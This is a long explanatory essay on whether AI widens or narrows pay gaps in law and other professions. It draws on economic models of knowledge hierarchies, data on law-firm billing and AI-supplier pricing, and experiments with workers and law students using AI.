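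The model's results are different if AI is abundant and can work without a person. In that case, people keep their jobs only if they can solve problems that the AI cannot. In Epoch AI's interview *Luis Garicano not so simple macroeconomics of AI*, Garicano says that people at the top could earn superstar incomes, but that fewer of them will do so as AI improves. In the limiting case, which is one of the futures Autor and Thompson describe, better and cheaper machines would leave human expertise with no economic value, so these professions would have no human superstars.

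Self-published fiction shows what can happen when AI enters a market where copying is already cheap. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) finds that revenue per book and the market share of books with no detected AI text both fell as books containing AI text filled the catalogue. Some of the AI books displaced human work at the higher levels of sales. The pattern reversed in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre that AI reached latest and least, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. But choosing a bad lawyer can cost a company far more than the few dollars a reader loses on a bad novel.

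### Paying for the best when stakes are high

Even a small edge can be valuable when the stakes are high. An edge of 1.5 percentage points is worth $750 in a $50,000 dispute, $150,000 in a $10m dispute and $15m in a $1bn dispute. The client in the $50,000 dispute may be content with an ordinary lawyer who uses AI, but the client in the $1bn dispute has good reason to hire the best lawyer available, even at several times the usual fee.

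The economist Alfred Marshall made a similar observation in the 1890s, in a passage that Adam Smith, Esq. quotes. He thought a rich client with a fortune or reputation at stake would hardly consider any price too high for the best barrister. He attributed barristers' high fees to the growth of wealth, whereas he thought better communications let exceptional businessmen operate on a larger scale. By this reasoning, a few lawyers can become very rich from a small number of cases while most clients go elsewhere. Earnings would then be concentrated without a few experts serving most of the market.

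Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, reach a compatible result with a model of AI "geniuses" that can produce new knowledge. In the short run, the best humans move to the questions furthest from what anyone already knows, where their advantage over AI is greatest. A law partner, for example, might give up loan reviews for disputes with no precedent. Clients would pay well for such work, but it also takes most of an expert's own time.

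AI might also widen the gap in performance. Buteau's *AI may give star employees more bargaining power* summarises a 2026 article in *Human Resource Management* which argues that stars gain more from AI because they have the expertise to use it well and more freedom to experiment. This argument applies to work that depends on judgment and context, rather than the bounded, repeatable tasks on which AI helps less experienced workers catch up.

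Stars may keep their income even if their advantage in talent disappears. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disputes Rosen's view that stars succeed because they are more talented. He argues that people enjoy artists more when others also know them, so luck can make a star of one of several equally talented performers. Clients who cannot judge legal advice may likewise choose a famous firm because other companies use it, even if AI makes less famous firms just as good.

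Large law firms were widening the pay gap between partners before generative AI could have had much effect. Adam Smith, Esq. reported in 2023 that some firms were aiming to raise the ratio of pay between their highest-paid and lowest-paid equity partners, partly to stop rivals from poaching their stars. Wider gaps since then may simply continue that trend.

Law360's *Associate Rates Hit $2,500 Per Hour, Outpacing Partner Hikes* reports that the highest associate rates are approaching $2,500 an hour and that associates' rates are rising faster than partners', particularly at the largest firms. This does not suggest that clients will pay a growing premium for a partner's attention over an associate's. Partners may still end up with the extra money, since billing rates are not the same as pay. But clients of the largest firms seem willing to pay a great deal for lawyers who are not yet stars,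 perhaps because of the firm's name.

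## The view that senior experts gain while juniors are replaced

Even the best lawyer can serve only as many clients as their working hours allow. Law firms have long eased that limit by giving most of the work to juniors, who bring a partner only what they cannot handle. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this arrangement as a knowledge hierarchy in 2000, and he and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg later extended the model to cover pay. If AI can take the juniors' place, partners could oversee far more work without hiring anyone, and beginners would lose the jobs in which they start their careers.

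### How juniors save a partner's time

Much professional knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully write it down. Nobody knows in advance who can solve a given problem, so it makes sense for a lower-paid worker to try first. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, gives the examples of the ladders from analyst to manager to partner and from trainee hospital doctor to senior physician.

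The theory gives a formula for a senior's span of control:

n = 1 / (h(1 − s))

Here *n* is the number of juniors one senior can support, *s* is the share of cases the juniors solve without help, and *h* is the senior's time per question as a fraction of the time a junior spends on a case.

Suppose *h* is 0.1. If juniors solve half their cases, a partner can support 20 juniors, who send up 10 questions. If they solve 80%, the partner can support 50. The partner still answers 10 questions, but they now come from 50 cases and are harder, because the juniors have solved the easier ones.

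Harder cases make senior knowledge more valuable. Compare a partner who could solve 95% of all cases with one who could solve 90%. If juniors solve the easiest half and pass up the rest, the better partner solves an average of 9 out of every 10 cases passed up, and the other solves 8. If juniors solve the easiest 80%, the better partner solves 7.5 out of every 10 and the other solves 5. The same difference in knowledge now produces two and a half extra solutions instead of one, so firms competing for partners would pay more for it.

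The span also rises if asking for help takes less of the senior's time. Cutting *h* from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the span. Garicano and Thomas Hubbard looked for this effect in *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* (2018), using confidential census data on American law offices from 1977 to 1992. They estimated that coordination became easier over the period, so that hiring a first associate multiplied a partner's skill by about 30% more in 1992 than in 1977. Changes in how lawyers organised their work explained about two-thirds of the growth in inequality among the highest-earning lawyers, but much less of the widening gap between those lawyers and the rest.

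This supports the link between a partner's span and pay. But the partners in the study increased their span by using associates more effectively, and AI may let partners increase theirs without associates.

### AI as a junior or as an adviser

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to the model. Each person's knowledge is measured from 0 to 1, as the share of cases they can solve alone. Before AI, people with less knowledge become juniors and the most knowledgeable become seniors. The best juniors work for the best seniors, because juniors who ask fewer questions let a senior support a larger team.

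In Ide and Talamàs's model, all AI agents have the same level of knowledge. An autonomous agent can do anything a person with that knowledge can, so it can take on cases as a junior or answer questions as a senior. A non-autonomous agent can only give advice. Ide and Talamàs call autonomous AI "basic" if it knows as much as someone who was a junior before AI, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who was a senior.

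They illustrate the model with an example in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and *h* is 0.5. By their equations, the top 24% of people are seniors before AI. Then a basic autonomous AI arrives that can solve 42.5% of cases. The most knowledgeable 30% of people switch to supervising AI agents. Others move up to advise the remaining human juniors, so 47% of people are now seniors. About 11% work alone.

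The people who remain juniors get worse help. The weakest junior used to take questions to someone who could solve 76% of cases, and now takes them to someone who can solve 53%.

With an advanced autonomous AI that can solve 85% of cases, by contrast, only people who know more than the AI can still be seniors. Some of the seniors who know slightly less than the AI go back to routine work. The weakest juniors get better advice than before because they ask the AI.

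The table gives pay in the same example, where solving one case is worth 1.

| Case | Pay of someone who can solve nothing alone | Pay of someone who can solve everything | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 4.4 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 | 7.5 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 | 3.7 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 | 4.7 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.5 |

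Autonomous AI helps the top expert because it ends the competition for good juniors. Before AI, firms had to pay juniors more than the juniors could earn working alone. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more AI agents than people can supervise, so some agents work alone. The price of an agent then falls to what it can produce by itself, and an expert who works with agents keeps the rest of what they produce together.

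AI that can only advise produces nothing by itself, and it is so abundant that its price falls to zero. A beginner with a free adviser that solves 85% of cases can earn 0.85, so senior people have to offer juniors more to work for them. This cuts the top expert's pay from 1.58 to 1.24. But total output is lower than with autonomous AI, because computing power that could be handling cases sits idle.

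The difference between AI that advises workers and AI that works autonomously may explain why studies of AI seem to conflict. Ide and Talamàs point out that the experiments in which weaker workers gained most tested AI as an adviser. Some studies of job advertisements report falling demand for entry-level staff, which looks more like the effect of a basic autonomous AI. A law firm could see both effects if its associates use a chatbot for advice this year and its partners give the associates' work to AI agents next year.

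People in the middle may do worst. With autonomous AI, anyone whose knowledge matches the AI's always earns less than before, because firms will pay that person no more than they pay for the AI. In the example, such a person's pay falls from 0.58 to 0.43 with the basic AI and from 1.00 to 0.85 with the advanced one. As AI improves, the heaviest losses could move from new associates to experienced ones, while beginners start to gain from its advice.

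### What the results assume

Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that a basic autonomous AI makes juniors worse off, with those who lose out to it taking lower pay or different work. Everyone in the model still has a job, because Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always another case to work on at the same price.

The result that some people at the top always gain holds only when *h* is below a threshold, which is 0.75 in the example. Above that threshold, answering questions takes so much of seniors' time that teams are small, and in an earlier version of the paper even the most knowledgeable people can lose. The result also fails if AI can solve everything.

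In the model, people's knowledge is fixed, so a trainee never becomes a partner. The model therefore cannot show whether replacing trainees now leaves firms short of seniors later. It also assumes that employers can observe knowledge perfectly, and it leaves out partners who are paid for a famous name or a list of clients.

Real AI systems also fall between autonomous and non-autonomous AI. Ide and Talamàs note that tools such as Harvey can review documents and analyse contracts on their own but cannot deal directly with clients or argue in court. They suggest that the practical effects will probably lie between those of the two types.

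They offer anecdotal support from professional firms. A 2022 survey of mergers lawyers by the legal software company Litera found that AI document review had let juniors spend more time with clients and on legal analysis, much as the model predicts when basic AI pushes some juniors into harder work. In investment banking, Beane and Anthony (2024) found that junior analysts were becoming more distant from senior partners as AI took over work they used to do together. This fits the prediction that juniors will get help from less knowledgeable people. Neither study shows what happened to pay.

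### A law firm with only partners

In the model, a firm can consist of one senior and a group of AI agents. Pierson Ferdinand, a partner-only law firm, is close to this. Law360's *Pierson Ferdinand Passes 300-Partner Milestone* reports that former FisherBroyles lawyers launched the firm. It opened in January 2024 and had 300 partners by September 2026, according to Artificial Lawyer's *‘Zero Associates’ Firm Pierson Ferdinand Hits 300 Partners* (2026). The firm says it trains no juniors "by design".

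Pierson Ferdinand's statements appeared in a blog post by Harvey, which supplies the firm's AI and has an interest in the story. They show that experienced lawyers think they can practise without associates, but give no figures for what the partners earn or how much work each one handles. Some of the firm's growth may have little to do with AI. Artificial Lawyer says that Pierson Ferdinand shares some features with older firms made up mostly of senior lawyers, such as Gunnercooke. It suggests that many good lawyers want to leave large firms that rely on leverage but do not want to work entirely alone.

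All 300 of Pierson Ferdinand's partners had to learn their work somewhere, presumably in many cases as associates at firms that still had them.

### Partners' reviewing time as the bottleneck

If AI can draft a contract in minutes, the slowest step may be waiting for a partner to read it. In Garicano's account of the model, the scarce input is the time of people who handle the problems AI cannot solve. That scarcity should raise their pay.

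The span formula probably overstates how far partners can stretch their time, however. It assumes that a junior who cannot solve a case knows it and asks for help. An AI system can produce a confident draft with a mistake in it, so a careful partner has to check the cases it seems to have solved as well. If checking takes a fraction *v* of the time a junior would spend on each case, the formula becomes

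n = 1 / (v + h(1 − s))

Suppose a junior would spend 50 hours on a case. Checking the result takes the partner one hour, so *v* is 0.02, and answering a hard question takes another five, so *h* is 0.1. The table shows how much work one partner can oversee, measured by the number of juniors who would otherwise be needed to do it.

| Share of cases AI solves | Span if the partner sees only hard cases | Span if the partner checks every case |
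|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 14 |
| 80% | 50 | 25 |
| 95% | 200 | 40 |

With checking, the span cannot exceed 50, however good the AI becomes, unless partners check faster or trust the AI enough to skip some cases. At 95%, the partner spends four-fifths of their time checking and a fifth on hard questions.

A shortage of reviewing time does not necessarily favour partners. Checking a standard lease for errors takes training but seldom a partner's knowledge, so a firm could hire experienced associates to do it and keep partners for the hard questions. That would preserve some jobs below the partners, though probably fewer than before, and new graduates could not fill them. But if clients or insurers insist that a partner personally approve everything, partners also keep the premium for reviewing.

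### When AI can answer the hard questions

The case for senior gains is strongest while AI can do juniors' work but not seniors'. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the pay of a senior who supervises AI agents is

(k − a) / (h(1 − a))

where *k* is the share of cases the senior can solve and *a* is the share the AI can solve. Each agent's output rises from *a* to *k* with the senior's help, and the senior keeps the difference on every agent in the team. The table uses the earlier value of 0.1 for *h* and ignores checking.

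| Share of cases AI solves | AI agents per senior | Pay of a senior who can solve 95% | Pay of a senior who can solve 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| 80% | 50 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 0.9 |

Better AI increases the pay ratio between these two seniors but lowers the pay of both, because each still receives 10 questions and can answer fewer of them. Once AI can solve 90% of cases, the weaker senior can solve no case that AI can't, and earns only what one person can produce alone. The better senior's pay falls to the same level, just under 1, when AI reaches 95%.

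Only someone who could solve every case would keep earning 10. A partner who gains when AI replaces associates may lose out a few years later.

This version of the model puts all knowledge on one scale, so whoever can solve a hard case can solve every easier one. But in practice, lawyers and AI systems are good at different things. An AI system may recall more case law than any partner but be worse at judging how a nervous client will behave under cross-examination. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), Ide and Talamàs allow for two kinds of knowledge, with AI better at one and people better at the other. They find that people's pay can rise even as AI improves at what people do best.

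Suppose that out of 100 cases, only AI can solve 30, only a lawyer can solve 20, either can solve 10 and neither can solve 40. The AI tries every case first, solves 40 and passes the other 60 to the lawyer. The lawyer solves 20 of those, or a third, and in this model the lawyer's pay depends on that success rate. If the AI then learns to solve 5 of the lawyer's 20 cases and 20 of the 40 that neither could solve, it passes on only 35. The lawyer solves 15 of those, or 43%. Clients need the lawyer for fewer cases, but the lawyer spends less time on cases that neither can solve and earns more.

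If the AI instead learns 10 of the lawyer's cases and 5 of the hopeless ones, the lawyer's success rate on referred cases falls to 22%. The lawyer would then do better taking new cases directly and solving 30% of them, which is still less than the original third.

The happier outcome depends on lawyers sometimes being unable to build on AI's unfinished work. If they can fully combine its knowledge with their own, they start out earning more, but improvements in AI's weaker area always cut their pay, because every case it newly solves is one the lawyer was already helping to solve.

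In both models, there is always more work, so a senior can supervise more AI agents as their questions become rarer. Clients may not have that much work. Suppose they have enough for 100 juniors, and *h* is 0.1. If AI solves half the cases, answering the rest takes five seniors. If it solves 80%, two are enough, and at 95% one senior could do it in half the working week. The seniors no longer needed would compete for the remaining work and push down its price.

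Law firms could look for harder work, but Roberts and Wilkins warn in their essay for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession that the Big Four accounting firms, companies' own senior lawyers and new firms built around AI already do it.

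## The view that clients and AI suppliers take the gains

When experts compete for work, their clients pay less. If AI lets every law firm do a job in fewer hours, a firm that keeps the saving may lose the job to one that charges less. Most of the gain may then go to clients, AI suppliers or the owners of firms with the best data and systems, leaving little for junior staff or star professionals.

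### How the fee divides the saving

In the earlier example, one partner has four associates, who together bring in $4.8m a year in fees and cost $2.4m. Suppose AI halves the hours the work takes, so two associates can do it. The table leaves out the cost of the AI.

| How clients pay | Fees | Cost of associates | Partner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $4.8m | $2.4m | $2.4m |
| By the hour, same rates | $2.4m | $1.2m | $1.2m |
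| By the hour, rates up 50% | $3.6m | $1.2m | $2.4m |
| Unchanged fixed fee | $4.8m | $1.2m | $3.6m |

AI saves the firm $1.2m in associates' costs whether clients pay by the hour or a fixed fee. Under hourly billing at the old rates, clients save $2.4m, because they also stop paying the partner's margin on the hours no longer billed. The partner therefore loses $1.2m by adopting AI, and has little reason to adopt it unless new work fills the gap or clients would otherwise leave. If clients pay a fixed fee and it stays the same, the partner keeps the whole $1.2m saving.

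A fixed fee protects the partner only until the next negotiation. A client who knows that the hours have halved can ask for a 25% discount, which would cut the fee to $3.6m and return the partner's profit to $2.4m. If the client can easily switch firms, the fee may fall further, since any fee above $1.2m would cover the associates' costs at a rival with the same AI.

If the firm still bills by the hour at the old rates, the pay gap between the partner and the remaining associates also narrows, though nobody in the firm is better off. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), similarly finds that AI could reduce wage inequality across the economy by displacing high-income workers.

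### What clients are asking for

Some of the largest buyers of legal work now want a share of what law firms save by using AI. HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Citigroup has begun asking law firms to bid for work and to explain how much AI saves them. Morgan Stanley plans to use competitive bidding for most of its outside legal work by the end of 2026, with alternatives to hourly billing such as fixed fees. Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves and expects to share in the savings.

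Changes to law firms' pricing are mostly still plans. Gretta Rusanow, who heads Citi's advisory services for law firms, told the Financial Times that she was not yet seeing a formal, firm-wide shift away from hourly billing. She expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly fees for complex work. 9fin, a financial news service, reports that the largest clients have started asking for discounts, but that the requests are at an early stage and hard to quantify.

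Clients can more easily claim a saving if they can see it. *Couples counseling at Legalweek 2026* (Engelland, 2026) reports that clients now ask firms to prove how much AI has saved on particular cases, and that most firms do not have the data. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg that clients billed by the hour pay less when AI saves time. But Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* reports that it is unclear whether any large clients' bills have fallen, since large firms had raised their rates by more than 10% in the previous year.

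Clients can also threaten to do the work themselves. Harris-Davison (2026) reports in *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* that companies increasingly use AI and their own lawyers for work they used to send out. In a survey cited in Law360's *Clients Are Driving The AI Revolution In Law Firms*, 65% of in-house legal staff expected wider use of generative AI to reduce spending on outside lawyers. Companies were already finding ways to spend less before generative AI. Roberts and Wilkins, in an essay for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describe how in-house lawyers such as Tracey Yurko of the investment firm Bridgewater built "virtual law firms" that cut costs by more than half.

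Consulting offers more evidence of actual cuts. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reports that the Italian bank UniCredit spent 24% less on outside consultants in the first half of 2026, and France's Société Générale 9% less. The drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb has pressed its advisers to cut costs or accept fixed or performance-related fees. Greg Meyers, its chief digital and technology officer, does not mind if the advisers' profit margins grow, as long as the company shares in the savings. If the company is not satisfied, he says, "it has never been easier to take that work in-house".

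Consultants as a group have not lost revenue, however. The research firm Source Global expects clients to spend $420bn on technology consulting in 2026, 8% more than in 2025, partly because they want help with AI. Some clients are cutting spending on old kinds of work while others are buying new kinds.

### Law firms built around AI

A client who wants a lower fee has more bargaining power if another firm already offers one. General Legal, a law firm built around AI, charges a flat $500 to review and negotiate a contract. It estimates its profit margin on such work at about 40%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *How Do AI-Native Law Firms Work?* (2026), which implies about $200 in profit and $300 in costs per contract. Crosby, a similar firm, typically charges about $400 per contract, according to the research company Sacra.

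Associates at the largest US firms charge an average of $798 an hour. If one of them needed five hours to review a contract, the client would pay about $4,000. General Legal would charge $500 and make $200, so the client would save $3,500 and get nearly all the gain. The saving is probably smaller for many customers of firms like General Legal, because these customers are often young companies that would otherwise have used a cheaper lawyer or none.

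Large firms are most exposed to this competition on work they already do for fixed fees. Best Law Firms' *Clients Want the AI Future Now. Are Firms Dragging Their Feet?* reports that more than 70% of the firms it surveyed offer alternatives to hourly billing. The most popular is a flat fee, usually for routine work. A partner who hopes to keep the same fee while AI halves the hours may be undercut by General Legal or Crosby.

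The lawyers at these new firms may not keep much of the profit either. Crosby is split into a software company and a law firm that advises clients, partly because of professional rules. The share of the profit that goes to the software company's investors depends on what the law firm pays for the software.

### What AI suppliers can charge

Clients gain less if AI suppliers charge firms most of what the firms save by using AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a supplier with market power that can charge both a usage fee, which rises with use, and a fixed access fee. Usage fees make each job more expensive, so firms charge their customers more. Access fees discourage new firms from entering the market. If a regulator caps only one of the fees, the supplier raises the other.

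The most the supplier can charge is still what AI saves the firm, which is $1.2m a year in the fixed-fee example. If associates who have lost their jobs offer to work for less, so that each costs the firm $0.4m instead of $0.6m, replacing two of them saves only $0.8m, so the supplier has to lower its price to $0.8m or less.

Athey and Scott Morton show that displaced workers can lose twice, first when cheap AI lowers their wages and again when its price rises, which makes what they buy more expensive without bringing their jobs back. The model assumes that a country imports its AI, so the supplier's profits leave the economy. This assumption fits most countries better than it fits the United States, but a law firm's clients and partners lose those profits to the supplier wherever it is based.

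Legal AI suppliers reportedly charge far less than the ceiling. Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* puts Harvey's price at about $1,200 per user per month and Legora's initial price at about $250, before discounts. At $1,200, access for the partner and two associates would cost $43,200 a year, less than 4% of the $1.2m that AI saves.

Harvey does not publish its prices, and other estimates differ widely. Bind Legal, a competitor, traces the $1,200 figure to a 2024 report that gave it as the price per year, not per month. LEGALFLY, another competitor, used Harvey's cost calculator for companies' legal departments to estimate that they pay roughly $288 to $500 per employee per month. Even the highest of these figures is small compared with what an associate costs.

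Competition seems to be keeping prices down. Sacra reports that Harvey and Legora have both discounted heavily, and that Legora's average annual contract has fallen from about $280,000 to about $100,000. Small firms may still struggle to afford such tools. Legora initially required at least ten users at $250 each per month, so even a lawyer working alone would have paid $30,000 a year. It has since accepted smaller orders.

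AI suppliers may raise their prices. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that AI companies may be charging little for now in order to grow quickly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find large economies of scale in building the general-purpose models that other AI products depend on, and these may leave fewer suppliers in future. A law firm that has trained its staff and organised its files around one supplier's system would also find it expensive to switch.

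Bind Legal reports that Harvey says 80% of the 100 largest US law firms use its software. If nearly every large firm has the same tool, none of them can charge clients extra for having it. The gain then goes to clients if suppliers compete on price, and to suppliers if they do not.

### Narrower gaps between workers, wider gaps between firms

Even if every firm can buy the same AI, some may have better data to use with it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, model how AI could make workers more alike while widening the gaps between their employers. They first posted the paper in March 2026, but the abstract of its December revision is about young people's employment and does not mention the model.

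In the model, AI adds the same amount to every worker's output on a task, about 53% of what the average worker produces alone. If one worker produces 80 units alone and another produces 120, they produce about 133 and 173 with AI. The ratio between them falls from 1.5 to 1.3, but the gap stays at 40 units.

Firms differ in what Meng and Chen call complementary assets, which make AI more useful. These include data, computing power, and a firm's own expertise and ways of working. A large law firm, for example, may have records of thousands of past deals. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports that firms are racing to "extract the knowledge of their lawyers" and build it into AI systems. Like A&O Shearman's agents, these systems stay with the firm if a lawyer leaves.

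A firm's profit in the model is proportional to

K^(η / (1 − γ))

Here *K* is the firm's stock of complementary assets, *η* measures how strongly output responds to them, and *γ*, set at 0.55, measures how strongly output responds to labour. Meng and Chen estimate that AI raises *η* from 0.142 to 0.323, which raises the whole exponent from 0.32 to 0.72. A firm with ten times another's assets would go from making about twice the other firm's profit to making about five times as much.

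The effect on pay depends on how much of their profits firms share with staff. Meng and Chen assume that a firm with 10% higher profits pays about 2% higher wages. Overall wage inequality then hardly changes. The Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone earns the same to 1 when one person earns everything, rises by 0.005. If the wage difference were below about 1.7%, inequality would fall. Published estimates of that difference range from 0.7% to 2.5%, so the model cannot show whether inequality would rise or fall. Wider profit gaps between law firms would affect equity partners' incomes directly.

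The crucial assumption is that AI makes complementary assets more valuable. Meng and Chen show that it does if work done with AI depends on these assets more than traditional work does. If open-source models let any firm do the work well without much data or computing power, the effect reverses and inequality falls.

Meng and Chen did not measure AI's effect on profits or pay directly. They chose five of the model's parameters to match six figures based on earlier research, including experiments on AI and data on market concentration. One of the six was the 0.005 rise in the Gini index, so the model's agreement with that figure is not evidence for it. When they leave that figure out of the matching, the model predicts that the index will fall by 0.009.

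They also compared pay in 635 US occupations in 2019 and 2023. The 90/10 pay ratio within occupations fell by about 10% on average, but within broad groups of similar occupations, the change was not clearly different in those more exposed to AI. The data cover only the first months of generative AI and show which jobs it could affect, not which employers used it.

### More work at lower prices

Professionals may not lose out if lower prices bring in enough new work. In the partnership example, the price of each job halves if the firm keeps billing by the hour at its old rates. If clients then want twice as many jobs, all four associates stay busy and the partner still earns $2.4m. If they want only 50% more, the firm needs three associates and the partner earns $1.8m.

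Two industry reports from October 2026 suggest different effects of AI on law firms' workload. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) says that Clio, which sells software to law firms, finds AI is raising billable hours. Everlaw, which sells software for lawsuits and investigations, finds that companies' legal departments are using AI to cut their use of outside lawyers. Both could be right if law firms are finding new clients while existing ones send them less work.

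Large firms have also kept raising their rates. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025) describes a Citi survey of more than 200 firms, including 80 of the 100 largest by revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, demand for their work grew by 1.9%, rates by 9.6% and revenue by 11.3%.

Clients can pay less for each job even when rates rise. In the table, rates rise by 50% but clients pay 25% less because the hours halve. But if AI had cut the hours per job that sharply in 2025, demand for lawyers' time would have fallen unless clients brought much more work. Demand grew slightly, so AI had probably not yet saved these firms' clients many billed hours.

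## What experiments show about weaker and stronger workers

Some people expect AI to narrow pay differences, partly because they think it helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. Researchers have tested this by giving AI to some people and not others, usually at random, and comparing their work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues divide these studies into laboratory experiments, which control conditions closely, and field experiments, which show what people do in their usual jobs. In most experiments of both kinds, AI narrowed gaps in performance, though this does not necessarily narrow gaps in pay. In several of the exceptions, people had to decide for themselves which of the AI's advice to follow.

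### Early trials with office workers

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to professionals doing short writing tasks, such as press releases. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed a company as it introduced an AI assistant for customer-support staff. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and Kevin Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments on software developers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Some results are given in standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

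| Study | People | AI | Average effect | Effect by starting skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 professionals with degrees | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, time down 0.83 | Weaker writers gained more |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 customer-support staff | Assistant built on GPT-3, from 2020 | 15% more problems solved per hour | 30–34% for novices and the less skilled, little for the most experienced |
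| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4, 2023 | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster | About 43% for the weaker half, 17% for the stronger half |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more tasks | Less experienced developers gained more |

The gap between the weaker and stronger consultants probably narrowed both as a ratio and in absolute terms. If the weaker half started at 4 points out of 10 and the stronger half at 6, gains of 43% and 17% would take them to about 5.7 and 7.0. The ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 and the gap from 2 points to 1.3.

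The customer-support study also suggests why novices gained most. The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's most successful staff, so it gave novices methods they did not yet know. The best staff had less to learn from it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of studies in several fields, reports that the quality of the best staff's work sometimes fell and that the same person gained more on rare problems than on familiar ones.

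The review describes a similar pattern in medicine, where software that writes up doctors' notes saves time mainly for doctors who were slow at writing them and very little for those who were already efficient.

The tools in these studies are all old now. The customer-support assistant predates ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The studies are good evidence of what happened when AI was better than novices at many tasks but seldom better than experts.

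### Law students with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of how a language model affects people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 60 students at the University of Minnesota Law School each drafted four documents of the kind junior lawyers write: a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a contract between a homeowner and a house painter, a page of an employee handbook, and a memo advising a client.

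The students first watched about two hours of training videos on using GPT-4. One group then used it for the complaint and the contract, and the other for the handbook and the memo. Choi and colleagues graded the work on a four-point scale without knowing who had written it or whether the student had used AI.

| Task | Grade without AI | Grade with AI | Time saved | Slope without AI | Slope with AI |
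|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 24% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 21% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 12% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

General ability mattered less on the contract when students used GPT-4. Without AI, students who scored one grade point higher on another task scored an average of 0.56 points higher on the contract, but with GPT-4 this advantage fell to 0.19 points. It also shrank on the complaint. On the handbook and the memo, GPT-4 barely changed the average grade and did not clearly change the advantage.

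This comparison has a weakness because of how the groups were split. For the contract, the slope without AI comes from students' grades on the complaint, while the slope with AI comes from their grades on the handbook and the memo. Skill at drafting one legal document may simply predict skill at drafting another better than it predicts skill at writing memos. The spread of grades avoids this problem because it does not depend on comparing tasks. With GPT-4, the standard deviation of grades fell from 0.56 to 0.40 on the contract and from 0.59 to 0.50 on the complaint, so some narrowing probably did occur.

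GPT-4 saved slow and fast students about the same number of minutes, so the gap between them stayed about the same in minutes but grew as a ratio. On the complaint, the average saving was 39 minutes. With that saving, a student who would have taken 200 minutes would take 161, and one who would have taken 120 would take 81. The slower student would then take about twice as long as the faster one, instead of 1.7 times as long.

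An earlier study, Choi and Schwarcz's *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), had students sit law exams with and without GPT-4. The model helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Legal Cheek's *High flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* (2023) reports that weaker students' scores rose by 45% while scores at the top of the class fell by 20%. The gap would then narrow partly because the best students did worse. Choi and Schwarcz acknowledged limits in how they measured the effect, and the later trial found no such fall among strong students.

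Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a similar pattern in a 2026 trial of AI and legal learning, where weak memos improved and strong ones got worse after students revised them with AI. But every student used AI for the revision, and even without it, some weak memos would probably have improved and some strong ones would probably have gotten worse.

### Newer legal tools

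In October and November 2024, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two later kinds of AI with law students at Minnesota and Michigan (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026). OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, works through a problem in steps before answering. Vincent AI, from the legal software company vLex, looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, according to Michigan's law school magazine, Law Quadrangle (2025).

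The 127 students did better work with AI on four of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) puts the quality gains at 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. The published paper reports that productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five tasks. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations (false statements the AI made up), and work done with Vincent contained three.

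GPT-4 had made strong students faster without clearly improving their work, but o1-preview deepened the legal analysis on three of the six tasks, which could help strong students too. AI may therefore no longer narrow the gap between students as it did in 2023, though the averages do not show which students gained most. The kind of work that AI improves has also changed, since GPT-4 had helped most with drafting a contract, while neither newer tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement.

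### People with more and less education

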